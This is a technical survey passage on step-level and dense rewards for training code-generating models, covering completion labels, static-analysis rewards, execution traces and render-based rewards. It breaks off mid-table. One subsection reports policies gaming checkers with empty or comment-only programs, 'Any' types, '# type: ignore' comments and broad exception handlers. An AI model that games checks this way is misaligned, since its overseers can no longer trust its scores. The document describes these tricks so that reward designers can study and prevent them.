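The process reward model learns from the labels by regression. Dai and colleagues minimise the squared error

sum over labelled prefixes of ( R(x, y_1…y_m) − l_m )²

where x is the problem, y_1…y_m are the first m lines, R is the model's score and l_m is the label. They also tried cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, and found that squared error worked better.

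Squared error pulls the score toward the average label of similar prefixes. For a prefix that the search tests directly, that average is 1 − 2(1 − p)^20, which is −0.64 for p = 0.01, 0.28 for p = 0.05, 0.98 for p = 0.2 and nearly 1 for p = 0.5. The score therefore separates hopeless prefixes from difficult ones quite well, but hardly distinguishes a prefix that works one time in five from one that works half the time. If writing `best = 0` cuts the policy's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.2, the prefixes before and after that line will both almost always get +1, so the labels will rarely reflect the drop.

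The alternative is to label each prefix with the share of its completions that pass. Zhang and colleagues do this for FunPRM, again with a squared-error loss, and the drop from 0.6 to 0.2 would then appear directly in the labels. This takes more compute, because the policy has to write all K completions instead of stopping at the first success, and every prefix needs its own estimate. The extra compute is less of a problem for FunPRM than for a line-based method because its programs have only a few functions each.

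The share of completions that pass is also noisy. With 20 completions and a true pass rate of 0.5, the standard error is 0.11, and for the difference between two neighbouring prefixes it is 0.16. A drop of 0.2 from one line to the next could easily be chance. *Cliff Tokens* (2026), which looks for tokens that sharply reduce the chance of solving a mathematics problem, makes the same point about absolute drops. It adds that sampling more completions is impractical when testing every token, because the computation grows with the square of the solution's length.

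In mathematics, the share of successful completions seems to be a better label than "any success". Luo and colleagues trained reward models on both, using eight completions per prefix. The model trained on shares judged 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for the model trained on "any success". *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) compared several labelling strategies and also got its best results from shares. The advantage may be smaller for code, where a wrong completion must pass several tests before it can make an "any success" label wrong. Label type had only a small effect in CodePRM's comparison, which is consistent with this, although that comparison concerned thoughts rather than lines.

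Some methods compromise between the two. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* divides the success estimate after a step by the estimate at the start of the solution, and uses a ratio of 0.5 as the threshold for a good step. This allows for hard problems, where even a flawless prefix has a low success rate. The number of completions also varies with difficulty, starting at 16 and growing until more than ten are correct. This avoids wasting completions on easy problems, but a problem with a 1% success rate would need over a thousand before step labelling could begin.

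### Editing a reference solution

Completions are unnecessary if a correct program is already available. *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the reference solutions in MBPP, a collection of 974 short Python problems. Its method, PRLCoder, labels every prefix of a reference solution as positive without running anything.

To get negative examples, a second model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, rewrites one line at a time. It either mutates the line, which should change what the line does, or refactors it, which should preserve its behaviour. The program then runs with only that line of the reference code changed. The label is positive if the program passes every test and negative otherwise. The method then hides the lines after the rewritten one, so the reward model receives the problem, the reference code up to that point and the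 new line. In the published version of the paper, Ye and colleagues describe doing the same with blocks.

Each label requires rewriting one line and running the tests once, and it doesn't depend on luck in sampling. The method does need good tests, however. MBPP supplies three per problem, and some incorrect mutated lines passed all three, so Ye and colleagues had a model write extra tests meant to cover every path through the code.

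PRLCoder checks whether a line works with one particular ending, which is different from what complet-and-test labels measure. If the reference is the version of `longest_run` in which line 2 reads `best = 1 if xs else 0`, mutating that line to `best = 0` makes two tests fail, so `best = 0` gets a negative label. If the reference is instead the version with the repair on line 10, `best = 0` is part of the reference and gets a positive label. The label therefore depends on which of the two repairs the reference happens to contain.

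Harmless changes can also get negative labels. For example, renaming `run` to `current` only on line 3 breaks the program because later lines still refer to `run`. A policy that had written `current = 1` would have used the new name from then on, so completions from that line would have shown that the change was harmless.

The resulting training set has 3,469 positive and 2,674 negative examples. On held-out examples, the reward model was right 76% of the time, compared with 56% for always answering "positive". It was right on 84% of positive examples and 65% of negative ones, so it accepted about a third of the bad lines.

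The training data also differs from actual use because all the code before a rewritten line comes from a correct reference. The model never sees a line that follows an earlier mistake, although a policy in training will produce many of those. Another model generates the mutations, so they may also differ from the errors the policy makes. Ye and colleagues checked this by comparing the types of error in their dataset with those in code from their base model, and found that the two distributions overlapped substantially.

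*StepPRM-RTL* (2026) relies on references even more heavily. It starts from the premise that RTL code, which describes digital circuits, can only be verified once it is complete. A step scores well if it matches the corresponding step of a canonical solution, and it gets partial credit according to how closely the code so far aligns with the finished canonical code. The method takes very little compute because it neither samples completions nor runs partial designs. But like other measures of textual similarity, it gives lower scores to correct designs that take a different approach.

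### Correcting labels against finished programs

In FunPRM, Zhang and colleagues keep the sampled labels and try to correct them. A finished program's label comes directly from the unit tests, so it is far more reliable than the noisy estimate used to label a partial program. A reward model trained on good partial labels should also judge finished programs well. If it doesn't, some of the partial labels are probably wrong, and one can work out which changes to them would have improved its judgments.

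The method stores one adjustable correction for each partial program, adds it to the sampled share and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. Training then repeats two steps. The first updates the reward model's weights φ once, using the corrected labels:

φ' = φ − η · ∇ L( scores of partial programs, corrected labels )

L is the loss and η is the learning rate. The second step measures the loss of the updated model φ' on finished programs, using the test results as labels, and adjusts the corrections to reduce that loss. This is a form of meta-learning, in which one training process tunes the inputs of another. Calculating this adjustment exactly would require second derivatives, so Zhang and colleagues approximate it by shifting the weights slightly in two opposite directions and comparing the gradients.

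With a squared-error loss one can see what this does to a single label. Let f(s) be the score of a partial program s, f(x) the score of a finished program x, and R the test result of x. Raising the label of s changes the loss on x in proportion to

( f(x) − R ) · ( ∇f(x) · ∇f(s) )

The second factor is large when s and x are similar to the model, meaning that an update that raises the score of one also raises the score of the other. If the model overrates a failing program, the first factor is positive, and the method lowers the labels of similar partial programs. If the model underrates a passing program, the method raises the labels of similar partial programs.

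The correction therefore uses evidence from finished programs that the model treats as similar, and adds no new evidence about the partial program itself, because it involves no further sampling of completions. This can cancel random noise, but it can also pull a partial label away from the true chance of success and toward the outcomes of complete programs, which an outcome reward model already learns from. Because each label has its own correction, only the starting values and a small learning rate do much to prevent this. Zhang and colleagues chose separate corrections over a neural network because coding datasets are small and a network would probably overfit.

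The measured benefit of correcting the labels is tiny. On 131 recent LiveCodeBench problems, selecting among o4-mini's programs with FunPRM solved 80.9%, compared with 80.2% when FunPRM was trained on uncorrected labels, a difference of one hard problem. Zhang and colleagues also credit the correction for FunPRM's lead over Skywork-PRM, an existing open model, but the two models differ in their training data and in how a step is defined, so the comparison cannot isolate the correction's effect. *DreamPRM-Code* had used the same kind of correction shortly before.

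A more direct test, rare for code, would compare a reward model's step scores with careful human judgments. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) makes this comparison for a related task, writing tests that reveal a bug in a given program. Its process reward model, trained on filtered step labels, agreed with a separate human-verified set 77% of the time. Outsiders would find it hard to run such a check on models that score program text. *Keep the Lineages Alive* (2026) reports a search in September 2026 for a step-level code reward model with released weights, a declared licence and demonstrated step-level scoring on function completion. The search found two step-level models, neither of which met all three conditions.

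## Rewards from compilers, type checkers and static analysis

Completion labels depend on the policy that writes the completions and on random sampling. Compilers, type checkers and other static analysis tools avoid both problems. They examine a program without running it and always return the same findings for the same code. Masud and colleagues contrast such deterministic checks with learned reward models, whose scores can drift as models change.

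A compiler or parser rejects text that breaks the language's grammar. A type checker, such as MyPy for Python, works out what kind of value each expression holds and reports mismatches, such as dividing a string by a number. Linters such as Pylint and Ruff flag undefined names, unused variables, unreachable code and poor style, and security analysers flag risky patterns.

Each finding normally consists of an error class, a message and a position. If line 7 of `longest_run` contained `rum` instead of `run`, Ruff would report error F821, the message "Undefined name `rum`", and line 7, column 30. Ruff would report this even if every test used an input like `[1,2,3]`, for which line 7 never executes.

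These tools find no error in the original `longest_run`. Every name is defined, the types agree and every line is reachable. A linter might flag the missing docstring and a strict type checker the missing annotations, but neither has information about what the function should return for `[5]`.

### Turning a position into a token reward

A diagnostic gives a line and perhaps a column, while the optimiser works on tokens. The training code therefore converts the reported position into a range of characters and adds a penalty only to the tokens that overlap it. If the tool gives only a line number, every token on that line gets the penalty.

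Some results, such as a failed unit test, apply to the whole program rather than to a specific position in the code. *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues, 2026) maps linter findings to tokens but divides the test result evenly among all the code tokens. Any explanation around the code gets zero reward.

An even split is not quite neutral in PPO, which credits each token with the rewards that arrive from that token onward. If a reward R is split over T tokens, then without discounting the token at position t gets credit for only

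R · (T − t + 1) / T

The first token gets credit for all of R, and the last token gets credit for R/T. In `longest_run`, this makes the signal weakest at `return best`, one of the two places where a repair would work.

The reported position is also not always where the mistake is. Suppose line 7 is missing its closing bracket and reads `best = max(best, run`. Python versions before 3.10 report a syntax error at the `else:` on line 8, while later versions report the unclosed bracket on line 7. Both positions are defensible, because a programmer would fix line 7, but the policy could still have closed the bracket until it wrote `else` on line 8, which made the program unrecoverable.

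Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues use a grammar check, adapted from SynCode, that flags invalid tokens as the policy generates them. For syntax, such a check can in principle find the exact first token after which no continuation is valid, whereas completion labels estimate that token by sampling.

Type checkers can report an error away from its cause. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a temperature converter whose header declares the temperature `T` as a string. MyPy reports errors in the two formulas that do arithmetic on `T`. The formulas are correct, and changing the declaration to `float` would clear both errors. A penalty at the reported positions would therefore fall on the correct arithmetic rather than the faulty declaration.

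### Graded error rewards from 2022 and 2023

Early work based the reward on the type of error but not its location. *CodeRL* (2022) gave a program a reward of −1.0 if it did not compile, −0.6 if it raised a runtime error, −0.3 if it failed a test and +1.0 if it passed every test. A policy that never solves a problem still gets some signal from these rewards, because some failures score higher than others.

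CodeRL can also reward a wrong program, because it subtracts a baseline program's reward from the reward of each sampled program. The policy writes the baseline by always choosing the most probable next token. If the baseline does not compile, its reward is −1.0, so `longest_run`, which is wrong and has a reward of −0.3, ends up with −0.3 − (−1.0) = +0.7, and training makes it more likely.

To distinguish between tokens, CodeRL trained a second model, the critic, to predict which of the four outcomes a program would have. It then weighted each token by the probability the critic assigned, at that point, to the actual outcome. This locates mistakes only roughly, because once the critic has detected one, the probability can stay high for all the tokens that follow, including correct ones.

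*Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shojaee, Jain and colleagues, 2023) introduced PPOCoder, which used the same four reward values. Where no tests were available, the reward was +1 if the code compiled and −1 otherwise. PPOCoder also rewarded similarity to a reference solution in syntax and in the flow of data between variables.

In one experiment without tests, a model with 220 million parameters had to complete Python functions whose last 25 tokens were missing. Training it with PPOCoder raised the share of completions that compiled from 52.1% to 97.7%, but the share that exactly matched the original code barely changed, from 42.61% to 42.63%. Shojaee and colleagues take the stable match rate as evidence that the policy did not switch to trivial code that compiles easily. Exact matching misses correct code written differently, but the experiment provides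 no evidence that learning to write code that compiles made more completions correct.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *RLTF*, added the position of the error. Their method applies an extra penalty of −0.3, and the type of error determines where it goes:

| Error | Where the penalty goes |
|---|---|
| Undefined name, wrong type, index out of range, most syntax errors | The reported line |
| Timeout, excessive recursion, program cut off at the length limit | The whole program |
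| Wrong indentation, unclosed triple quotes | Nowhere, because the cause is hard to locate |

Many errors appear only when the program runs, so RLTF uses runtime messages as well as compiler messages. Execution-grounded credit assignment locates most faults from runtime values but treats syntax errors as a separate case.

Because a line is much shorter than a program, Liu and colleagues multiply the line penalty by the ratio of program length to line length. In an 80-token program with an error on a 10-token line, each token on that line gets −0.3 × 8 = −2.4. The total penalty is the same as if all 80 tokens had received −0.3.

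The experiment used APPS, a benchmark with 5,000 test problems. Adding the penalty to the whole-program error rewards raised pass@1 from 1.37% to 1.41%, or about two more problems. With a thousand samples per problem, the share solved rose more, from 18.3% to 19.3%. But the comparison doesn't isolate the value of knowing the error's position, because it also adds an extra penalty. A fairer control would have applied the same extra penalty to the whole program.

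### Dense rewards without an ablation

Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues report a much larger gain, which raises the same question. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with PPO on 5,000 coding tasks. Unit tests had a weight of 0.7 in the reward, while the grammar check, Ruff's findings and a data-flow comparison had a weight of 0.1 each. Pass@1 rose from 46.0% to 65.3% on MBPP, and from 41.3% to 55.6% on MBPP+, which has more tests per problem.

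These results compare the model before and after training. No run combines the same rewards into a single score at the end of the program, so the gain could come entirely from training on tests, which supply most of the reward and aren't tied to a location in the code. The paper claims that the dense signal significantly speeds up convergence, but also says that systematic ablations are still needed to establish what token-level rewards contribute.

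Some of the improvement may come from formatting, because the evaluation uses a text pattern to extract the function from the model's answer. A model that learns to present its code in the expected form will score higher even if the code is no better.

In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) show how much format can matter. They trained diffusion language models, which fill in a masked program over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. The training problems were so hard that test rewards stayed near zero. One alternative reward was Pylint's overall score for the program, divided by 10 to give a value between 0 and 1.

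A model called DiffuCoder solved 67.1% of HumanEval with the Pylint reward and 53.9% with the test reward. A reward for producing any extractable code gave 65.2%, so most of that difference required no static analysis. On the harder LiveCodeBench, the Pylint reward gave 15.5%, the test reward 14.9%, and a reward for valid syntax alone 7.3%. A second model, Dream-Coder, did better on LiveCodeBench with the syntax reward (7.7%) than with the Pylint reward (4.0%).

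The test reward's main weakness here was probably sparsity. When DiffuCoder was trained with the test reward and shown a random quarter of the reference solution's tokens, it scored 68.1% on HumanEval and 16.3% on LiveCodeBench, both higher than with the Pylint reward and no hints. Skipping test execution did shorten each sampling round by 9.4%, though.

### Types and security as goals of their own

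Static rewards make more sense when the aim is to improve something that the tests do not measure. Yao and colleagues average two rewards: the pass rate on unit tests, and a static score that is 1 if the checker finds nothing and 0 otherwise. Programs that do not run get −1. For a Qwen2.5-Coder model with 7 billion parameters, the results on 519 programming problems were:

| Training reward | Passes all tests | No type or maintainability finding | Both |
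|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| Tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| MyPy only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| Tests and MyPy | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

Adding MyPy to the test reward greatly increased the share of clean programs but left the share of correct programs unchanged. At other model sizes, the share of programs passing all tests rose from 25.1% to 30.6% with 0.5 billion parameters and fell slightly, from 56.1% to 55.5%, with 3 billion.

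The case for security checks is stronger. Yao and colleagues built an analyser that checks, among other things, whether user input can reach a database query without being made safe. On 85 database tasks, training the 7-billion-parameter model only on tests reduced the share of programs in which the analyser found no problems from 88.2% to 5.9%. Ordinary tests do not attack the program, so the model loses no reward by writing vulnerable queries. When the model was rewarded for both passing tests and satisfying the analyser, the share was 100%, and it still solved 85.9% of the tasks, compared with 87.1% for tests alone.

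This analyser errs toward false alarms rather than missed vulnerabilities. Safe code can therefore lose reward if its safety is hard to verify, which pushes the policy toward code that is easy to analyse. *SecureCodeRL* (2026), a small pilot study, uses the security checker Bandit in a similar way. It subtracts a penalty when code that passes its tests triggers serious findings.

All of these rewards apply to finished programs, and most static tools need code that parses. *Reinforcement Learning from Automatic Feedback for High-Quality Unit Test Generation* (2024) trains a reward model to predict a static analyser's quality score, and this model can also estimate a score for partial or unparsable code. But the model can make mistakes that the analyser would not, so this approach loses some of the reliability that makes static tools attractive.

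### Satisfying the checker without improving the code

In early experiments, Yao and colleagues based the reward solely on whether a checker reported no problems. The policy learned to earn this reward by writing empty programs or programs containing only comments.

A model can also get the same reward in less obvious ways. In the temperature converter, declaring `T` as `Any`, a type that largely turns off checking for that value, clears both arithmetic errors just as `float` does. A `# type: ignore` comment suppresses MyPy's errors on its line. Yao and colleagues measure quality with the same kind of checker that supplies the reward, so these tricks would count as improvements unless the checker forbids them.

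A model can also exploit graded error rewards by wrapping its program in a broad `except Exception` handler. This can turn a runtime error into an ordinary wrong answer, which raises CodeRL's reward from −0.6 to −0.3 without fixing anything. Pylint reports such handlers by default, so a linter reward would partly counteract this.

Including tests in the reward discourages empty programs, but averaging the test and static scores can still rank an incorrect program above a correct one. With type annotations added, `longest_run` satisfies MyPy and still passes three of its five tests, so Yao and colleagues' formula gives it (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8. A correct version without annotations gets only (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. The correct program would rank first if the static score counted only when every test passed, as the reasoning score does in Fan and colleagues' method.

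### How much is left to gain

Rewards for compiling matter less as models improve. Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues also tested their method on 80 robot-programming tasks. The original 1.5-billion-parameter model produced a Python error, usually a syntax error, on 77 of them. After training with a simulator as the main reward, it produced Python errors on only 11 tasks and solved 14. An untrained 7-billion-parameter model produced Python errors on only 5 tasks and solved 30. Its other 45 programs had no Python errors but broke the simulator's physical rules or did not complete the task. Teaching that model to avoid Python errors could therefore have fixed at most 5 of its 50 failures.

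Rare compilation errors, like rare successes, produce little training signal under GRPO because the compilation part of the reward has no effect in a group where every program compiles.

Type checks can probably improve generated code more than syntax checks can. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) found that, on average, 94% of the compilation errors in TypeScript written by open-weight models were type errors and only 6% were syntax errors. *Automated Type Annotation in Python Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on adding type annotations to existing Python code. MyPy found errors in about 11% of the results from GPT-4.1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, and in 34% of those from the older GPT-4o-mini. The strongest current models may well make fewer type errors.

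Type errors can also be removed without changing the model's weights. The TypeScript study restricts the model to well-typed code as it writes, and the Python study gives MyPy's messages back to the model and asks for a corrected version. A type-check reward has to improve on these methods to justify the extra training.

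## Locating faults with execution traces and runtime values

Static tools find nothing wrong with `longest_run` because the mistake is in the values its variables hold when it runs. An execution trace records those values. It lists the statements that ran on one input, in order, with the result of each. Here is the trace of `longest_run` on `[1,2,3]`, written as numbered comments:

```
 1  def longest_run(xs):             # (0) xs=[1,2,3]
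 2      best = 0                     # (1) best=0
 3      run = 1                      # (2) run=1
 4      for i in range(1, len(xs)):  # (3) i=1   (6) i=2   (9) loop ends
 5          if xs[i] == xs[i-1]:     # (4) False (7) False
 6              run += 1
 7              best = max(best, run)
 8          else:
 9              run = 1              # (5) run=1 (8) run=1
10      return best                  # (10) returns 0
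```

Lines 6 and 7 never ran, so `best` kept its starting value to the end.

A coarser trace records values only at the end of each basic block, a stretch of code that always runs from start to finish without branching. Lines 2 and 3 form one block, lines 6 and 7 form another, and lines 4, 5, 9 and 10 are each a block. The block-level trace on `[1,2,3]` is therefore 2–3, 4, 5, 9, 4, 5, 9, 4, 10, which has nine entries instead of ten. The reduction is larger for programs with longer blocks.

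### Masking code that never ran

The simplest use of a trace is to find out which statements ran. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *StepCoder*, reasoned that code which no test executes cannot have affected the reward, so they left its tokens out of the training update. The update therefore neither penalizes unexecuted code when a program fails nor credits it when the program passes.

They trained a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model with PPO on APPS+, a cleaned-up version of APPS. They used a curriculum in which the policy first completes the end of a reference solution and later writes more and more of it. With both masking and the curriculum, the model solved 36.1% of the test problems. With the curriculum alone, it solved 35.5%, or about 11 fewer of some 1,840 problems. Masking helped more without the curriculum, raising plain PPO from 31.7% to 34.6%.

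Masking removes the most code when a program crashes early, because nothing after the crash runs. A program that runs to the end and returns a wrong answer has usually executed most of its code, so masking removes only the lines in branches it did not take. The five tests of `longest_run` together execute every statement, so masking removes nothing.

Looking only at failing tests would narrow the search somewhat. The input `[5]` executes only lines 2, 3, 4 and 10, which include both lines where a single change repairs the program. Choosing among those four lines requires looking at the runtime values.

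### Giving the trace to a language model

LDB, the system Zhong, Wang and Shang (2024) present in *Debug like a Human*, runs a program on a test it has failed and records the variables' values before and after each basic block. A language model then judges whether each block does what the task description requires, explains its verdicts and rewrites the program. This process can repeat up to ten times.

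With GPT-3.5, LDB raised the share of HumanEval problems solved from 73.8% to 82.9%, a gain of 15 problems. The gain was 12 problems when GPT-3.5 explained its program line by line without recorded values, and 11 when it was asked to imagine the trace. The recorded values therefore helped, but most of the improvement was possible without them.

Zhong and colleagues also compared blocks with single lines and whole functions, and blocks gave the best results. They suggest that a single line often means too little on its own for a model to judge, while checking a whole function leaves out the values inside it.

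LDB does not train the model, though its verdicts could serve as step labels. The difficulty is that the trace contains only the actual values, so the model has to infer the intended ones.

In *NExT*, Ni, Allamanis and colleagues (2024) trained Google's PaLM 2-L to fix bugs using execution traces. They wrote each trace into the buggy program as numbered comments, much like those above, but listed only variables that changed and left out the middle iterations of loops. The model read the program, the trace and the tests, then wrote an explanation of the bug and a fix. Ni and colleagues kept the explanations whose fixes passed all the tests, trained the model on them and repeated the cycle.

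| Condition | Fixed before training | Fixed after training |
|---|---|---|
| With traces | 23.2% | 49.3% |
| Without traces | 19.0% | 44.1% |

Training helped about equally in both conditions, and most of the final five-point gap existed before training. A model trained with traces but tested without them fixed 40.8%, less than the model that never had traces. It had apparently learned to read traces rather than work them out.

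On a second benchmark, removing the traces at test time lowered the score by 13.1 points for a model that wrote fixes directly and by 4.4 points for one that explained the bug first. Written reasoning therefore seems to replace part of what a trace provides.

NExT uses the trace only as part of the model's input. The training signal is still an outcome reward, so a poor explanation stays in the training data if its fix happens to pass the tests.

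### Comparing the program with a reference solution

*Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation* (Kumar, Kumar and Gupta, 2026) uses traces to decide which tokens receive the reward. Its method, EGCA, needs a correct reference solution for every training problem. It runs the policy's program and the reference on a test that the policy's program fails, and looks for the first point where their values differ.

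The comparison makes sense only if the two programs work in similar ways. A second language model, the debugger, extracts constraints from the reference, such as which data structures or kinds of loop a solution may use. These constraints go into the policy's prompt. A program's reward is its pass rate, or 0 if it breaks a constraint. Its advantage A is this reward minus the average reward in a group of 16 programs.

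EGCA then sorts the programs into four categories, checking them in this order:

| Category | Condition | Share of samples | Tokens that receive the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Compile or runtime error | 8% | The reported location |
| Constraint | Breaks a constraint or is not comparable with the reference | 12% | All, evenly |
| Correct | Passes every test | 45% | All, evenly |
| Logic | Runs but fails a test | 35% | The location of the first difference |

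The comparability check parses both programs and compares their syntax trees and control-flow graphs, which show the possible routes through the code. If the similarity scores are below fixed thresholds, EGCA does not try to locate a fault.

These rules can penalize correct programs. For example, Python's `groupby` function can solve the `longest_run` problem in a single expression. If the constraints require an explicit loop, that solution gets a reward of 0 despite passing every test. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this problem but say it appears rare in their data. They suggest skipping the constraint checks for programs that pass all tests.

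For a program in the logic category, EGCA takes the first failing test and divides the run into segments, 12.4 on average. Each segment corresponds to a span of tokens and ends with a snapshot of the program's state. If S_k is the program's state after segment k, and S_k^ref is the reference's state at the matching point, the first difference is at

k* = min { k : S_k ≠ S_k^ref }

The advantage of token t is then

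- A / |span| if t is in the span for segment k*, and 0 otherwise, for a logic error;
- A / T for every token of a correct program or a constraint violation, where T is the program's length.

Syntax errors follow the first rule, with the reported error location as the span. In every category, the token advantages add up to A.

Suppose `longest_run` has 80 tokens and an advantage of −0.4. Splitting the advantage evenly gives each token −0.005. If EGCA locates the fault in a four-token line, each of those tokens gets −0.1, twenty times as much, and the other 76 get zero.

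Kumar and colleagues illustrate the method with a program that finds the length of the longest strictly increasing subsequence of a list. The program compares elements with `>=` instead of `>`, so it returns 4 rather than 3 on `[1,3,3,5]`. Its run matches the reference until it compares the two 3s. It then extends a subsequence that the reference does not extend, so the method penalizes the comparison.

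A language model, the debugger, uses the aligned programs and their traces to identify k*, the location where they first diverge in meaning. A literal comparison could flag differences that do not matter, because two programs may name their variables differently, store intermediate results in another form or take a different number of steps. The default debugger is Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. Its errors affect the location but not the reward, which comes from the tests and the constraints.

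Using the pass rate as the reward can lead EGCA to reinforce the mistake it has located. `longest_run` passes three of its five tests, so its reward is 0.6. If the group's average is 0.3, its advantage is +0.3. EGCA still classifies it as a logic error and puts the entire positive advantage on the faulty span. Training then reinforces the mistake much more strongly than if the advantage were split evenly. This can happen whenever a failing program scores above its group's average, which is most likely on hard problems where few programs pass. A binary reward would avoid this, because a failing program could never score above the average.

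### How the reference determines the faulty line

`longest_run` has two one-line repairs, and either repaired program could serve as the reference. The first test it fails is `[1,2,3]`, which gives these values:

| Point in the run | `longest_run` | Reference with line 2 repaired | Reference with line 10 repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| After line 2 | `best` = 0 | `best` = 1 | `best` = 0 |
| After the loop | `best` = 0, `run` = 1 | `best` = 1, `run` = 1 | `best` = 0, `run` = 1 |
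| Returned value | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the reference repairs line 2, the two runs first differ at line 2. If it repairs line 10 instead, the runs are identical until the program returns, so they first differ at line 10. PRLCoder's labels depend on the reference in the same way. Ideal completion labels would mark line 10 as the error whichever reference the dataset contained.

The choice can also affect correct programs. Suppose the reference has the repair on line 2, and half of the policy's programs that contain `best = 0` end with the correct version of line 10. Each correct program's positive advantage is spread evenly over all its tokens, while each incorrect program's whole negative advantage falls on the four tokens of `best = 0`. If the advantages are equal in size, the net effect on that line is strongly negative, so training discourages it even though it leads to a correct program half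 the time. If the negative advantage were also spread evenly over all tokens, the updates to that line would roughly cancel.

Kumar and colleagues say that the reference is used only for analysis and that the policy never imitates it. In this example, though, the policy would move toward the reference's way of initializing `best` even though it never sees the reference's code. Comparing each program with the closest of several references for the problem would reduce this effect but not remove it.

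### How much the location helps

Kumar and colleagues trained the same DeepSeek-Coder model as Dou and colleagues, also on APPS+, and measured pass@1:

| Training | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 78.6% | 65.4% |
| GRPO | 79.0% | 67.4% |
| EGCA, first difference | 82.1% | 68.9% |
| EGCA, last difference | 80.2% | 67.5% |
| EGCA, random segment that ran | 79.6% | 67.1% |

EGCA solved about 5 more of HumanEval's 164 problems than GRPO did, and took 18% more training time. The GRPO baseline did not have the constraints in its prompt, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of locating the fault.

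The run with random locations is a better control, assuming it kept the constraints. It concentrates the advantage just as sharply but in an arbitrary place, and it does about as well as GRPO. Choosing the first difference instead gained 2.5 points on HumanEval and 1.8 on MBPP, which is the best evidence that the location matters. But 2.5 points is about four HumanEval problems, and the comparison includes no measure of variation between training runs.

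The scores given for masking unexecuted code, 78.7% and 67.0%, are lower than GRPO's. They are also identical to the scores that Dou and colleagues published for the complete StepCoder, including its curriculum and PPO. It is unclear whether they come from a new run of masking alone, so they are weak evidence of how EGCA compares with masking.

Another concern is that the policy might be learning from the debugger's knowledge of how to solve the problems. Kumar and colleagues tested this by training the policy to imitate a teacher model's programs, which lowered its HumanEval score to 60.9%, and by training it directly on APPS+ solutions, which lowered the score to 71.9%. They also used the teacher's critique as the reward, which gave 76.3%. All three did worse than EGCA, but imitation can fail for other reasons.

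Third, they varied the debugger:

| Debugger | Debugger's own score (HumanEval / MBPP) | Policy trained with EGCA (HumanEval / MBPP) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 70.7% / 69.2% | 78.9% / 66.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 84.8% / 79.2% | 82.1% / 68.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not reported | 83.7% / 67.8% |

Kumar and colleagues emphasize that the policy trained with the smallest debugger beat that debugger by 8.2 points on HumanEval. This shows very little, because the policy already scored 78.6% before training. With that debugger, EGCA did no better than GRPO on HumanEval and worse than GRPO on MBPP, where the policy also scored below the debugger. EGCA beat GRPO only with debuggers that were probably better at programming than the policy. Locating a fault may require that much skill, or some of the debugger's knowledge may in fact reach the policy, but these experiments cannot distinguish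 the two explanations.

The paper appeared at a workshop at ICLR 2026, and its experiments cover one policy and two benchmarks of short functions. Kumar and colleagues conclude that credit assignment, not sparse rewards, is the main bottleneck once a model writes plausible code. That may be true of their training data, where 45% of the sampled programs were already correct. Rewards are still sparse on problems that the policy almost never solves. Locating faults could help there, but no one has yet run experiments on such problems.

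### Training models to predict runtime values

A model that could work out runtime values as it wrote code might avoid some mistakes. *CodeRL+* (2025), a separate method from the CodeRL of 2022, supplements the usual reward for passing tests with a training signal that connects a program's text with its behaviour when it runs. It does not try to locate faults. In the experiments by Kumar and colleagues, CodeRL+ scored 81.6% on HumanEval, within one problem of EGCA, and 67.4% on MBPP, the same as GRPO.

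*CWM* (2025), by Meta's FAIR CodeGen team, applies the idea at a larger scale with Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model with openly available weights. Between pretraining and reinforcement learning, the team trained it on records of Python execution and of agents working in Docker containers (isolated software environments). The model can simulate a Python program step by step and predict how the variables change. StepCodeReasoner (2026) continues in this direction.

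When a program is finished and safe to run, an interpreter gives the same information exactly, and usually with much less computation. Prediction is more useful when the code is incomplete, or slow or impossible to run. After writing `best = 0`, for example, a policy could predict the result for the input `[5]` before generating the return statement.

Even a perfect prediction would only show that the function returns 0. The model would still have to work out from the task description that the answer should be 1.

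### Scoring partial drawings

Some programs produce useful output before they are complete. In image-to-code generation, a model receives a picture and writes a program that draws it. Kaduri, Feingold and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Intermediate Renders for Image-to-Code Generation*, studied two such formats: SVG, which describes images as shapes, and TikZ, which draws diagrams in LaTeX documents. After each drawing command, their method adds any missing closing syntax, renders the picture so far and compares it with the target. If F_j is the similarity score after command j, the command's reward is the change

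Δ_j = F_j − F_(j−1)

For instance, a command that raises the similarity from 0.50 to 0.58 scores 0.08. If the next command covers part of the picture and lowers the similarity to 0.55, it scores −0.03. Unlike EGCA, this method needs no reference program or debugger, because the target picture is part of the task.

The tokens before a command's end receive a share of its reward that shrinks with distance. If command j ends at token b_j, then token t gets

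process advantage = sum over commands ending at or after t of λ^(b_j − t) · Δ_j

With λ = 0.9, a token ten positions before the end gets 35% of the reward, and one fifty positions before gets less than 1%, so most of the credit stays close to the command that produced it. Passing some credit back to earlier commands is useful because a command can make the picture temporarily worse, for example by drawing a dark background that later shapes will cover. Results were worse at λ = 1, where distance does not matter, than at 0.9.

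The full method adds this term, multiplied by a constant, to the ordinary GRPO advantage for the finished picture. The outcome term is still needed because a program can consist entirely of helpful commands and stop too early. Kaduri and colleagues compared the two rewards separately and together, starting from the same 4-billion-parameter model. On a test set of illustrations, the results were:

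| Training reward | Similarity to the target (out of 100) | Pixel error | Program length in tokens |
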